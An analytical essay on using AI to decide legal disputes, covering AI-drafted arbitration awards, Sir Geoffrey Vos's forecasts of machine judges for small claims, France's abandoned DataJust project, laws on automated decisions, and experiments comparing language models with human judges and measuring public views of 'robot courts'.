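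Courts have had few chances to rule on the issue. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the claimant accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide a dispute. A federal court in California dismissed the case in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the alleged use of AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. The article also raises the question of how anyone could detect excessive reliance when an award contains no obvious sign of it, such as an invented case.

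Parties who use the AI Arbitrator agree to let it make a preliminary decision, so they could hardly complain later that AI took part. Bates and Torres-Fowler expect losing parties to argue about disclosure, the fairness of the procedure and whether the human arbitrator exercised independent judgement. Independent judgement would be very hard to prove or disprove, because the parties never see the draft and, under the rules, promise not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff as witnesses. They can request copies of case documents, but not those the association considers privileged or confidential.

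This secrecy could harm winners as well as losers, because winners would find it just as hard to show that the arbitrator had been careful. Publishing each draft beside the final award would solve that problem but give every loser a list of changes to dispute. A sealed record of what the arbitrator read and changed would be better, and a judge could open it if someone seriously challenged the award.

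Enforcement abroad is less certain. Most international enforcement relies on the New York Convention of 1958, a treaty under which countries recognise one another's arbitration awards. The law firm Akin Gump suggests that a loser might argue that the award was not "made by arbitrators", as the treaty requires, or that enforcing it would violate the country's public policy. The firm thinks a human arbitrator's final decision reduces the risk from the first argument but may not remove it. The law firm Gowling WLG notes that French law requires a human arbitrator. The association has left cross-border disputes for a later phase, so for now the uncertainty would matter mainly if a losing party kept its money in another country.

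States may also impose limits. In January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill to bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. Horton thinks a complete ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with federal law, because the Supreme Court has prevented states from interfering with the basic features of arbitration. By July the association was not offering binding AI-led arbitration in California, though its release notes gave no reason. A ban on delegation might not cover the AI Arbitrator. A court would have to decide whether an arbitrator who reads a draft, agrees with it and signs it unchanged has delegated the decision.

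## The proposal to let machines decide small court claims

Businesses that choose AI-led arbitration agree to give up a court hearing, but a public court can force a defendant to take part and uses state power to enforce its decision. Sir Geoffrey Vos, head of civil justice in England and Wales until he retired in October 2026, nevertheless expects machines to decide many routine claims in public courts. In speeches in 2025 and 2026, he explained how this might happen and where he thinks it should stop.

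### Why Vos expects it to happen

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) called it inevitable that "basic economics" would lead to machines informing or directing routine judicial decisions. Both parties would have to agree at first, but Vos thinks they would soon do so routinely, once they saw how much time and money a machine saved. His most frequent example is assessing compensation for a personal injury. In *What a difference a year makes*, Vos (2025) estimated that an AI could do this in a couple of minutes, while the wait for a judge's decision might be two years.

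AI is also adding to the courts' workload. *Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age* (Vos, 2026) reports a noticeable rise in County Court claims. Vos says nearly everyone with a legal problem now asks a chatbot first, and the chatbot can draft a claim for free. Suppose a court that receives and decides 1,000 claims a month starts to receive 1,100. After a year it has a backlog of 1,200 claims, and a new claimant waits about five weeks longer. After five years the extra wait is six months. The court could hire more judges, but software would probably be much cheaper.

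This argument depends on machines being as reliable as judges. Vos thinks they soon will be, but he acknowledged in August 2026 that most countries had neither built the specialised systems needed nor tested them for reliability and bias (Vos, *John Lehane Memorial Lecture*, 2026).

Vos also thinks small disputes don't need the same care as large ones. In *Justice for all, justice for the accused* (Vos, 2026), he said most people are content with a "rougher and readier solution" when only £50 is at stake. The expected-cost test supports him, since a mistake about £50 does little harm. But £50 matters more to some people than to others, and in the same speech Vos said that the public now expects justice to be equally available to rich and poor. Rougher justice for small claims is hard to reconcile with that expectation, because poorer people tend to have smaller claims.

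It is hard to predict what people will accept. Vos remembers a school debate in which most people thought the public would never tolerate speed cameras. In his *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* (Vos, 2025), he also reconsidered his earlier view that people would never let machines make emotional decisions. Others had persuaded him that some parents might prefer a machine to take the emotion out of a custody dispute. Speed cameras are a weak precedent, though, because they only take measurements. Vos's other favourite example, eBay, reportedly resolves 90% of its disputes without human intervention. But that can include disputes in which the seller agreed to a refund, so the figure doesn't show how many a machine decided.

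Other senior judges are more cautious. Andrew Bell, the chief justice of New South Wales, calls his approach "relatively conservative" and worries about biased algorithms, invented cases and chatbots that abandon a confident answer when challenged. Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, thinks AI should never displace human judging, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. Official policy in England and Wales is also against machine decisions for now. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued in October 2026, allows AI to "support but not replace" judges' decisions. Sir Colin Birss issued it as lead judge for AI, a month before he succeeded Vos.

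### Administrative decisions and final judgments

Vos accepts that a government may use software to set a pension or benefit payment, because anyone who thinks the amount is wrong can challenge it in court. A judge's decision is different because, after any appeal, it is "the end of the road". He concludes that people have a right to a final decision by a human, and that they should lose it only with their fully informed consent and after an open debate and a change in the law. The debate would have to settle which decisions must always stay with humans, and whether people may consent to a machine's decision in a criminal case or on appeal.

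However, this reasoning applies only to the last decision in a case. If the losing party can have a human judge decide the case again, the machine's decision is not the last one. Vos recognises this difficulty and suggests that machine decisions would be more attractive if people could appeal to a human.

Much then depends on the kind of appeal. As Vos points out, an appeal court doesn't overturn a decision just because it would have reached a different conclusion on the facts. If a plumber says he finished a job, his customer says he didn't, and a machine rules for the plumber, a judge on an ordinary appeal might find the customer more convincing and still let the decision stand. No human would have decided whom to believe, even though the customer had appealed to one. She would need a fresh hearing for that, and it would have to be cheap, since few people would pay £200 to appeal over £50.

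Someone also has to decide which cases are routine. A claim for an unpaid £400 bill looks routine until the customer says the signature on the contract isn't hers. A person reading her reply would probably see that the case was no longer routine. If a machine both sorts and decides cases, one it wrongly treats as routine might never reach a person.

Consent has a further weakness in public courts, because the state controls both options. If a human hearing takes two years because the government employs too few judges, an injured claimant who needs money for her care will choose the machine. She may understand the choice and still have little freedom to refuse. A government could get more people to consent by letting the queue grow. A legal limit on the wait for a human judge would therefore protect claimants better than a longer explanation of how the machine works.

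### Five reasons for keeping humans

In the Edinburgh speech that predicted machine decisions, Vos also gave five reasons why humans would remain important to justice:

1. Human judges will still be needed for final appeals about people's basic rights.
2. Humans must develop legal principles as society changes.
3. Machines decide quickly, but people need time, and help from other people, to understand and accept a decision.
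4. Justice depends on public confidence as well as on correct outcomes.
5. People will still need lawyers to explain the complexity of modern life.

Only the first two clearly require human judges. A lawyer or adviser could help people to understand and accept a machine's decision.

The argument from public confidence could support either side. Vos himself says that younger people are less hostile than older people to machines deciding cases. He also suspects that, in the past, litigants appealed against the erratic decisions of irritable judges no more often than against those of better judges. If so, people will put up with bad decisions from a human, and a low appeal rate would not show that a machine was deciding well. Confidence is also hard to measure because about half of all litigants lose. Researchers could allow for this by comparing people who lost before a judge with people who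 lost before a machine.

### How the law could stop developing

When earlier decisions fit a new case badly, judges develop the law by extending those decisions or departing from them. Vos warned in 2025 that an AI's decision reflects the state of knowledge at one moment, without "developing human thought". That might do no harm for a while, but he worried about the effect on later generations.

A simple model shows how this could happen with injury awards. Suppose courts have been awarding £10,000 for a certain injury, but attitudes change and human judges now think it deserves £15,000. The machine awards whatever the average was in the previous year. If humans still decide a share *h* of the cases, then each year:

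new average = old average + h × (£15,000 − old average)

| Share of cases humans decide | Average award after 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| 10% | £12,050 | £14,390 |
| 50% | £14,840 | £15,000 |

Awards never change if humans decide no cases, and if they decide a tenth, awards change but people injured in the meantime get too little. An appeal court could speed this up by ruling that all such awards should rise, and a machine could apply the new figure the next day. So the law can keep developing even if machines decide most routine claims, provided enough cases reach human judges. Courts should probably choose some of those cases at random, because people who can afford to appeal are not typical of injured people.

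Vos's more serious worry is that people may become unable to check what the machine decides. He mentions experiments in which machines gave equally compelling reasons for opposite outcomes. A judge who reads only the machine's reasons might therefore accept either decision. The judge would have to work through the evidence to check the decision properly, and that takes practice. Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, wants future lawyers to train without AI so that they can supervise it, as Hilborne (2026) reports in *Sales*. He predicts that a smaller and better-trained "expert cadre" of lawyers and judges will supervise it. Training would help, but it may not replace years of handling ordinary cases, which machines would take first.

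### Whether injury awards are as mechanical as claimed

Vos found support for his favourite example in a 2026 report by Le Club des juristes, a French legal think tank. The report recommended that courts consider using algorithms in compensation cases such as personal injury. Vos describes setting these awards as "very much a mechanical or algorithmic exercise" once a machine has access to every relevant recent decision.

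France had already tried something similar. A March 2020 decree (French government, 2020) gave the justice ministry two years to develop DataJust, an algorithm that would produce an indicative scale of compensation to inform judges and help victims and insurers settle. It would not have decided cases. The ministry hoped a free official scale would make awards more consistent, which is an outcome reason for using one.

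*DataJust* (2022), a presentation by the ministry's civil law department (the Direction des affaires civiles et du sceau), describes the project's software. It searched judgments from 2017 to 2019 for details of the victim and the injury, and for the sums that the victim claimed, the other side offered and the judge awarded for each type of harm, such as pain or disfigurement. Six lawyers labelled judgments by hand to train the software. The ministry abandoned the project in January 2022, according to the trade publication ActuIA.

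Some of the problems came from the judgments themselves. Some did not give the victim's date of birth or the date when the injury had stabilised. Others compensated types of harm that were missing from the standard French list, such as a pupil's lost schooling. In many cases, the sum awarded was also different from the value of the injury. Suppose a cyclist's injuries are worth €30,000 and the court finds her 25% to blame for the collision. She receives:

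€30,000 × (1 − 0.25) = €22,500

Software that recorded only the final sum would undervalue the injury by €7,500, so the DataJust team chose to enter the full amount by hand in such cases. It concluded that substantial human supervision was still essential, that each judgment contained very many details to extract, and that the number of judgments to learn from was limited. The team could not guarantee fully reliable results with the technology of the time.

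Current language models read documents far better than the software of 2022, and could probably find the 25% without help. But they can't supply a date of birth that the judge left out, or create more judgments about a rare injury. Courts could prevent such omissions by asking judges to record the main facts of each case in a standard form.

Once the court has valued the cyclist's injuries and fixed her share of the blame, the rest of the calculation is multiplication. But the judge has to assess how she and the driver behaved to decide that she was 25% to blame rather than 40%, which would reduce her award to €18,000. Her pain is also hard to value, because past awards show what courts usually grant for pain, not what hers is worth. Petitprez and Bigot, two French legal academics, describe algorithms that would give a range for each type of harm (*Standard humain ou standardisation algorithmique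 de l'évaluation du dommage corporel ?*). Under Robbins's rule, software could report that similar victims had received between €8,000 and €14,000, but a person would have to choose the figure for the cyclist.

Vos's description is therefore fair when both sides agree about the injury and the blame and disagree only about the amount. Those cases are among the easiest to settle without a judge, and a reliable scale would make settling them easier. Using the scale this way also avoids most of the problem of consent, because either side can reject the figure and go to court.

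### What courts already let AI do

In 2019, press reports claimed that Estonia was building a "robot judge" to decide small claims. The country's justice ministry later denied that any such project existed.

There is no good evidence of a robot judge elsewhere in Europe either. CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, keeps a list of digital tools for courts. CEPEJ's *2ème rapport sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle (IA) dans le système judiciaire* (2026) counts 176 of them, mostly European, and notes that nobody has reported a fully automated decision process with no human supervision. Of the 51 tools CEPEJ added in 2025, 33 support decisions, for example by summarising documents or calculating sentences and compensation from a scale. The list relies mainly on submissions from a network of national contacts, so it could miss a small experiment,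 but probably not a court that had replaced its judges.

One tool on the list comes close to what Vos has in mind for simple disputes. Amica, a website backed by the Australian government, suggests how separating couples could divide their property. It bases this on how long they were together, what each contributed and what each will need. The couple don't have to accept the suggestion, and they can then negotiate a binding agreement without going to court. The site is meant for couples who are still on good terms, so it provides little evidence of how well this would work for people who can't agree.

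According to Vos, judges in China, Brazil and Argentina already use AI extensively to inform their decisions. Chinese courts use it to find similar cases, draft documents and recommend sentences, but the Supreme People's Court instructed them in 2022 that AI must not decide in a judge's place. Brazil's Supreme Court uses software to sort appeals by legal issue and draft summaries, and national rules from 2025 make the judge responsible for reviewing the results. So AI officially only assists judges in both countries, although we can't tell from the rules how carefully judges check its work.

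English courts have piloted AI for narrower tasks, namely transcription, summaries, redaction and timelines of events (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). A judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work.

Vos thinks the hardest problem in this area is distinguishing decisions that a machine assists from those it makes. He expects that a judge with 1,000 machine recommendations to review would approve them because of time pressure. Reading the papers for half an hour in each case would take 500 hours, or about 14 working weeks. At three minutes a case, it would take a week and a half, and the signed judgments would look the same. Human sign-off therefore means little unless courts give judges enough time to check. The English pilots looked at how much checking was necessary, and publishing those results would help other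 courts decide how much time to allow.

### Suing a judge who may have used AI

In the United States, someone who suspects that a judge left a decision to AI has little chance of winning a lawsuit against the judge. T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer representing himself, sued Mari Parlade, a Nevada state judge, alleging that she had "relied wholly" on AI in his family case (Berman, 2026, *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made*). A federal judge, Gloria Navarro, dismissed the lawsuit in August 2026.

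American judges are generally immune from damages claims over their judicial work, even if they make mistakes or act maliciously. They lose that protection if they have no jurisdiction at all or if the act is not judicial. Phillips argued that both exceptions applied, because a decision delegated entirely to AI was not a judge's decision. Navarro rejected both arguments. Courts look at the kind of act, and issuing a ruling in a pending case is a normal part of a judge's job.

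According to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*, Navarro did not decide whether Parlade had used AI or whether a judge may do so. Immunity doesn't stop a litigant from appealing. But someone who appealed on the ground that AI made the decision would have the same trouble proving it as the loser of an AI-drafted arbitration, and a sealed record of the AI's output would help in both cases.

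### The law on automated decisions

No single law settles whether a machine may decide a court claim. Several restrict it in different ways.

| Law | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | In force in the EU |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The same kind of decision in the UK | In force since February 2026, with looser rules than the EU's |
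| EU AI Act | AI that helps courts apply the law, and some AI in education | Duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 |
| European Convention on Human Rights, Article 6 | The right to an independent and impartial tribunal | In force, but lawyers disagree about whether a machine could qualify |
| German Administrative Procedure Act, section 35a | Fully automated decisions by public authorities | In force since 2017 |

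Vos said that Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, "seemingly prevents" automated decisions that affect people's legal rights. But the article allows a fully automated decision if a contract makes it necessary, if a law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Vos's own conditions, consent and legislation, could therefore satisfy Article 22. The rules are stricter for sensitive information such as health records, which an injury claim almost always contains.

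Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated, but a human signature might not be enough to avoid it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score could itself count as an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. A machine's recommendation might likewise count as the decision if judges almost always followed it.

The UK's 2025 Act reversed the earlier default and generally allows fully automated decisions, provided that people are told about them, can challenge them and can ask a human to intervene. A decision counts as fully automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement. Most of the old restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive information. The change therefore makes claims for unpaid bills easier to automate than injury awards, which are Vos's usual example. Vos still thinks Parliament would have to pass further legislation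 before a machine could replace a judge.

A more basic obstacle is Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires an "independent and impartial tribunal". Vos argues that a machine probably isn't one because its training dictates its answers and it can't feel empathy or show mercy, though he says he can see both sides. His first reason is weak because, as he admits, upbringing and education shape human judges too. The second may be a good reason to want a human judge, but it has little to do with independence, which usually means freedom from pressure by the government or the parties. A better objection is that a government department might buy and update the system while also being a party to many of the cases the system decides.

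The EU's AI Act does not ban AI from advising judges, but it classes systems that help courts interpret facts and law, and apply the law to the facts, as high-risk. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can supervise them effectively. In education, the high-risk class includes AI that decides who gets a place, assesses what pupils have learned or monitors exams for cheating. It would therefore cover most software that marks exams, and probably software like Alpha's that uses test results to decide what a pupil studies next. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in mid-2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

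German law uses a different test from Vos's. A public authority may fully automate a decision only if a law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgement. Software could therefore charge a fixed fee for a late tax return, but not decide whether hardship justified waiving the fee. Vos would be less worried about automating the waiver decision, since the taxpayer could still challenge it in court.

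The German rule covers public authorities, not courts, but a similar test for small claims would have some appeal. It would let a machine enforce a fixed cleaning charge but not judge fair wear and tear. But it would not help with the dispute between the plumber and his customer. A judge who decides which of them is telling the truth has no discretion in the legal sense, because there is a right answer, yet finding it may be the hardest part of the case.

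## Experiments that compare AI and human judges

Vos's forecast assumes that machines will decide cases about as well as judges do, and that the people involved will accept the results. Researchers test the first assumption by giving AI models cases that human judges have already decided in an experiment. They test the second by describing a case to members of the public and asking how fair the procedure seems.

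### A war crimes appeal and a car accident

The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn asked 31 US federal judges to decide a simulated appeal, adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The case files varied in whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic, and in whether the lower court's decision agreed or conflicted with precedent (earlier rulings that courts normally follow). A judge who cared only about the law would respond to precedent and ignore the defendant's character.

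In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an appeal that human judges had decided in an experiment. GPT-4o followed precedent closely and ignored the portrayal of the defendant. Sympathy influenced the judges' decisions, while precedent had little visible effect. Law students in the same experiment had behaved much as GPT-4o did.

Changing the instructions made little difference. Posner and Saran (2025) asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. It sometimes mentioned the sympathetic facts but always treated them as legally irrelevant. This account comes from *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that an AI drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited.

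The evidence that judges neglect precedent is weaker than the contrast suggests, because the experiment included so few judges. If half of them saw each version of the precedent and about half of all the judges upheld the lower court, the two groups would have to differ by some 35 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Precedent could have mattered a good deal to these judges without the experiment detecting it.

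Posner and Saran's later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, used more judges and a newer model. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the paper compared how GPT-5 and 61 federal judges decided which place's law applied when a passenger was hurt in an accident while getting a lift from a friend. Posner and Saran varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law took the form of a rule or a standard. For example, a rule might always apply the law of the place where the accident happened, while a standard might apply the law of the place most closely connected with the dispute.

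GPT-5 got every case right. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on an April 2026 lecture by Posner. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but that difference could be due to chance.

Both models are now well behind the best available. Newer models should apply a clear rule at least as well, but how they respond to a sympathetic defendant depends on their training, so researchers would have to test them too.

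### Whether following the law more closely makes a better judge

These results could count for or against AI judges. In their favour, one could argue that justice requires consistency. If two defendants did the same thing and one wins his appeal because he seems likeable in the case file, the other has good reason to complain. Sympathy also tends to favour people whose lawyers tell a story well.

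Posner and Saran favour the other reading, that the judges' departures from the law are part of good judging. Legislators can't foresee every case, so a rule that usually works will sometimes produce a result that nobody would defend. Lawyers have traditionally called the power to correct such results equity. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* likewise says judicial fairness includes conscience as well as accuracy. In his lecture, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He thinks the models' resemblance to students is a bad sign, since experienced judges show some of this flexibility and students don't.

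The comparison with students proves less than Posner suggests. Few people would want students as judges, mostly because students know less law and have less practice weighing evidence. That doesn't show that their respect for precedent is a fault. Judges may have learned from experience when a rule should give way, or they may have become more confident in their own reactions.

One way to tell whether judges' exceptions are wise or arbitrary would be to see whether different judges make them in the same cases. If twenty judges independently spare the same defendant, they have probably noticed something the rule missed, but if only ten of them do, the outcome depends on which judge he gets. The accident case gives some support to the view that the exceptions are arbitrary, because the judges disagreed about a technical question and some misread the facts, so their decisions are hard to attribute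 to mercy.

A machine that follows the law strictly need not make merciless decisions, either. Sentencing law often requires judges to consider a defendant's history and the pressure he was under, and a machine that strictly followed that law would have to do the same. Problems arise when the law should allow an exception but doesn't. For routine claims, it might be sensible for a machine to apply the rule and a person to hear requests for exceptions.

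Posner suspects that models are so strict because they learn from the "official story" of the law. Judges write opinions that present the outcome as following from the rules, even when other motives influenced them, and models are trained on those opinions without access to the other motives. This explanation is plausible but untested. It also undercuts one of Posner's objections to AI judges, that the reasons they write may not be what produced their decisions. If human judges are moved by sympathy and then write opinions about precedent, the losing side can make the same objection to them.

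For close cases, Posner gives a different kind of reason for preferring a human judge: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." This reason is about process, since a human's coin toss is no more accurate than a machine's. It is a good reason when a judge's choice will guide later cases and the public needs someone to hold responsible, but it is weaker in a one-off dispute over a deposit.

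### Testing accuracy when nobody knows the right answer

Posner and Saran could count errors because the accident case had a correct answer. Most sentencing decisions don't have one, so *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), accepted by *Justice Quarterly*, uses the average of the judges' sentences instead. Every model tested came closer to that average than the judges did, and the paper concludes that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

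That conclusion is too strong, because anyone who avoids extremes can easily stay close to an average. Suppose five judges give the same offender 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 years. The average is 4 years, and the judges miss it by 1.2 years on average. A model that gives 5 years misses it by 1, so it is closer than the judges typically are, even if every sentence it gives is a year above the average. The average itself may also be unjust. The result is still good evidence that using models would make a defendant's sentence depend less on which judge they get.

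Bail decisions allow a better check, since researchers can see whether released defendants commit further offences, though not what jailed defendants would have done if released. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and software, finds that human predictions are sometimes as accurate as those of statistical risk tools and sometimes less accurate. In one study, judges had particular trouble with high-risk defendants, perhaps because they gave too much weight to whatever stood out in a file. In another comparison, a risk tool's recommendations misclassified more defendants than judges did and were needlessly harsh in recommending cash bail. Whether judges or tools do better therefore depends on which ones researchers compare.

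### Bias, wording and the choice of model

Sympathy did not affect GPT-4o's decisions, but a much larger test found that other factors besides the law do affect models' judgements. *LLMs on Trial* (2026) tested 16 models on 177,100 case descriptions that differed in details such as who was involved. If changing only the defendant's sex changes the sentence, for example, something other than the law has affected it. The test measured how often such changes altered a model's judgement, whether they pushed it in one direction, and whether its errors fell unevenly on different groups. It found widespread and systematic unfairness. *JustEva* (2025), which presents software for running similar tests, also reports significant deficiencies in the models of that year.

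These findings are compatible with Posner and Saran's. In the war crimes appeal, the model had only to uphold or reverse a decision, and precedent clearly favored one outcome. A slight bias would rarely change such an answer, but it could easily add three months to a sentence when the law allows five to fifteen years. If so, models are most trustworthy where the law leaves little discretion. A limit like Germany's would keep them out of many of the decisions in which their biases matter most.

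*LLMs in Court* tested GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and LLaMA on standard sets of legal tasks and found that small changes to the prompt materially affected their legal conclusions. This is a problem for judges who consult a chatbot for a neutral opinion. One American appeal judge asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. If the judge had asked whether a trampoline is "play equipment", the answer might have supported the opposite conclusion. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the idea that such consultations make judging more objective. Courts could reduce the problem by wording each question in many different ways and having a person decide when the answers disagree.

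Different models may also favour different legal theories. Suppose a supplier breaks a contract to sell steel because another buyer offers more. On one view the supplier has wrongly broken a promise, and on another the contract always allowed it to pay compensation instead. Rizner, who works for a company that sells legal software, argues in *The AI’s Philosophy of Contract* that because models differ on such questions, choosing a model is now a legal judgement. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* raises the same question about arbitration and describes a test on real disputes at Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. If the choice of model matters, a business that writes a particular model into its standard terms could gain an advantage that its customers would not notice.

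### How fair a robot court seems

The main experiments on public opinion began with Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. In September 2020 they recruited 1,710 people, chosen to be representative of the US population. Each read about a man who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail after an arrest for possessing marijuana, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He always lost. The scenarios varied in whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, whether there was a hearing, and whether the method was easy or impossible to follow. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent.

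Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. The averages for each type of case, worked out from the published estimates, are:

| Case | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Sentencing | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

The gap looks smaller for the refund than for the prison sentence, but chance could easily explain the difference. The type of case mattered far more than who decided it. People thought it fairer for an algorithm to send John to prison for the maximum term than for a human arbitrator to refuse him a refund. They may have distrusted private arbitration, or felt that the shop had cheated John but that a bank robber deserved the maximum term.

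A second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail case but had 5,086 participants, enough to measure the effects of the procedure more precisely. This time the gap was 0.58 points. A hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.29 points, and a method that people could follow raised it by another 0.30. An algorithm with both therefore seemed about as fair to participants as a human judge with neither.

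Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It closes the gap only when the human process is worse in other ways, because hearings and clear decisions raised the ratings of human judges by at least as much. Such unequal comparisons are still realistic, since someone with a small claim may have to choose between a human who reads the papers in a few minutes and a machine that lets them explain everything.

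The result for understandable decisions may not apply to today's AI. Participants read that the decider had used something like a flowchart, which let anyone work out how much each factor counted and what would have changed the outcome. A language model's written reasons are much easier to read than a flowchart, but they don't let anyone check how the model weighed the facts.

Chen and colleagues also looked for the cause of the gap. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of it, beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, doubts that the algorithm understood John's perspective for 12%, and doubts that he had had his say for 2%. The researchers suggest that the gap could shrink, or even reverse, as machines prove more accurate. That may be right, but someone who dislikes the idea of a robot judge will probably rate it lower on every question, including accuracy, so better evidence of accuracy might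 not change that person's mind.

### What being heard is worth

The value of a hearing is obvious when it affects the result. The camera buyer can point out that the smudge appears only in bright light, which nobody would learn from his photographs. But psychologists who study procedural justice have found that people often consider a process fairer when they can speak, even if they have little influence on the decision. Letting them speak treats them as members of the community whose views count. Similarly, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks law respects people by letting them argue about how a rule applies to them.

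This second benefit may not require a human listener. In the robot court, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm to assess. The hearing improved the algorithm's rating, and neither experiment found a clear difference between this effect and the effect on the human judge's rating. Perhaps participants cared mainly that John's arguments went into the decision, or perhaps people apply social habits to computers without thinking about it. The participants only read about John, so the experiments don't show whether he would have felt heard.

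### Adding a human signature

Most real proposals keep a person involved, so a follow-up study tested that arrangement. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had seen an algorithm's recommendation. They also varied whether the human's review was thorough or brief (NJB, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*).

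Adding a human reviewer eliminated the gap, even when the review was minimal. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment with 264 people. Participants rated an AI judge as less fair than a human judge but saw little difference between a human judge and a human working with AI.

The follow-up paper raises the concern of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate. The concern is justified, because if judges approve machine recommendations under time pressure, as Vos expects, the courts will apparently lose no public confidence. Providers of AI-drafted awards have the same incentive to pay someone to sign the awards without reviewing them properly, because the public doesn't seem to reward the more expensive review.

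In one study, the penalty remained despite human involvement. Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, asked 1,800 people about judges who used AI for bail and sentencing. Participants generally considered judges who relied on their own expertise more legitimate. Legitimacy, meaning a judge's right to decide, differs from the fairness of a procedure, which may explain part of the disagreement between studies.

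The two studies also give different impressions of how race matters. Fine and colleagues found that Black participants saw AI-assisted decisions as fairer than White and Hispanic participants did. In the 2026 follow-up, human review closed the gap completely for White and conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals. People with reason to distrust judges might welcome software as a check on them, or might doubt that a judge's review makes software safer. Courts should not assume from either study that a particular group will accept AI.

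### Whether people mind less in minor cases

The refund case gave little evidence that people accept AI more readily when less is at stake. A Japanese study suggests that the kind of dispute matters more than its seriousness. Fujita and Watamura (2026), in *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI*, asked 1,384 people whether AI or a human should decide each of 46 disputes. Answers ranged from 1 (definitely AI) to 4 (definitely human), with a midpoint of 2.5.

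| Dispute | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Two drivers run a red light and collide | 2.46 |
| An online purchase never arrives | 2.54 |
| A public official takes a bribe | 2.76 |
| A drunk person causes a commotion in a park | 2.90 |
| Someone is violent towards their child | 3.03 |
| A married couple files for divorce | 3.06 |

People wanted a human more for a commotion in a park than for bribery, although bribery is more serious. Fujita and Watamura conclude that people prefer humans for disputes about personal relationships and are more open to AI where a case seems to depend on formal rules. In a second study with 596 people, expectations of what AI could do predicted acceptance better than anything else measured. These results give Vos some support on unpaid bills and undelivered goods. They give less support to the idea that parents would want a machine to settle custody, although a few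 might.

These participants were reading about strangers or imagining disputes in general. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) instead had 164 people play sellers in a simulated dispute, with a human mediator, an AI mediator or none. But they were paid volunteers with no real grievance, and a mediator only helps the two sides agree. People who have lost $2,500 of their own money may object more strongly to a machine, or they may care only that they lost. The obvious next step is to ask people with real claims, which companies that already resolve disputes by software could do.

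### Acceptance is not the same as fairness

Research on policing and courts suggests that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. If people thought robot judges were unfair, a court that used them to save money might have to spend some of the savings on enforcing their decisions. The law professor Eugene Volokh argues in Reason that the public's refusal to accept a kind of judging may be reason enough to reject it, even if the refusal isn't rational. He also expects attitudes to change as people get used to AI. Public opposition is therefore a reason to delay or limit machine decisions, but a weak basis for a permanent ban.

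People's approval of a process doesn't prove that it is fair. In the robot court experiments, people misjudged in both directions. They marked down an algorithm that the researchers had described as highly competent, and they were as satisfied with a cursory human review as with a careful one. Surveys also can't settle whether a defendant has a moral claim to a human judge.

Chen and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that a government could hold long hearings that never affect an algorithm's decision, or give soothing explanations that are false. Either might still raise fairness ratings. Metikoš and Van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, set a more demanding test by tying the right to an explanation to the ability to contest a decision. To challenge a result, a tenant needs to know something specific, such as that the software misread the date on a photograph, and a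 polite paragraph about "all the relevant circumstances" would not tell them that.

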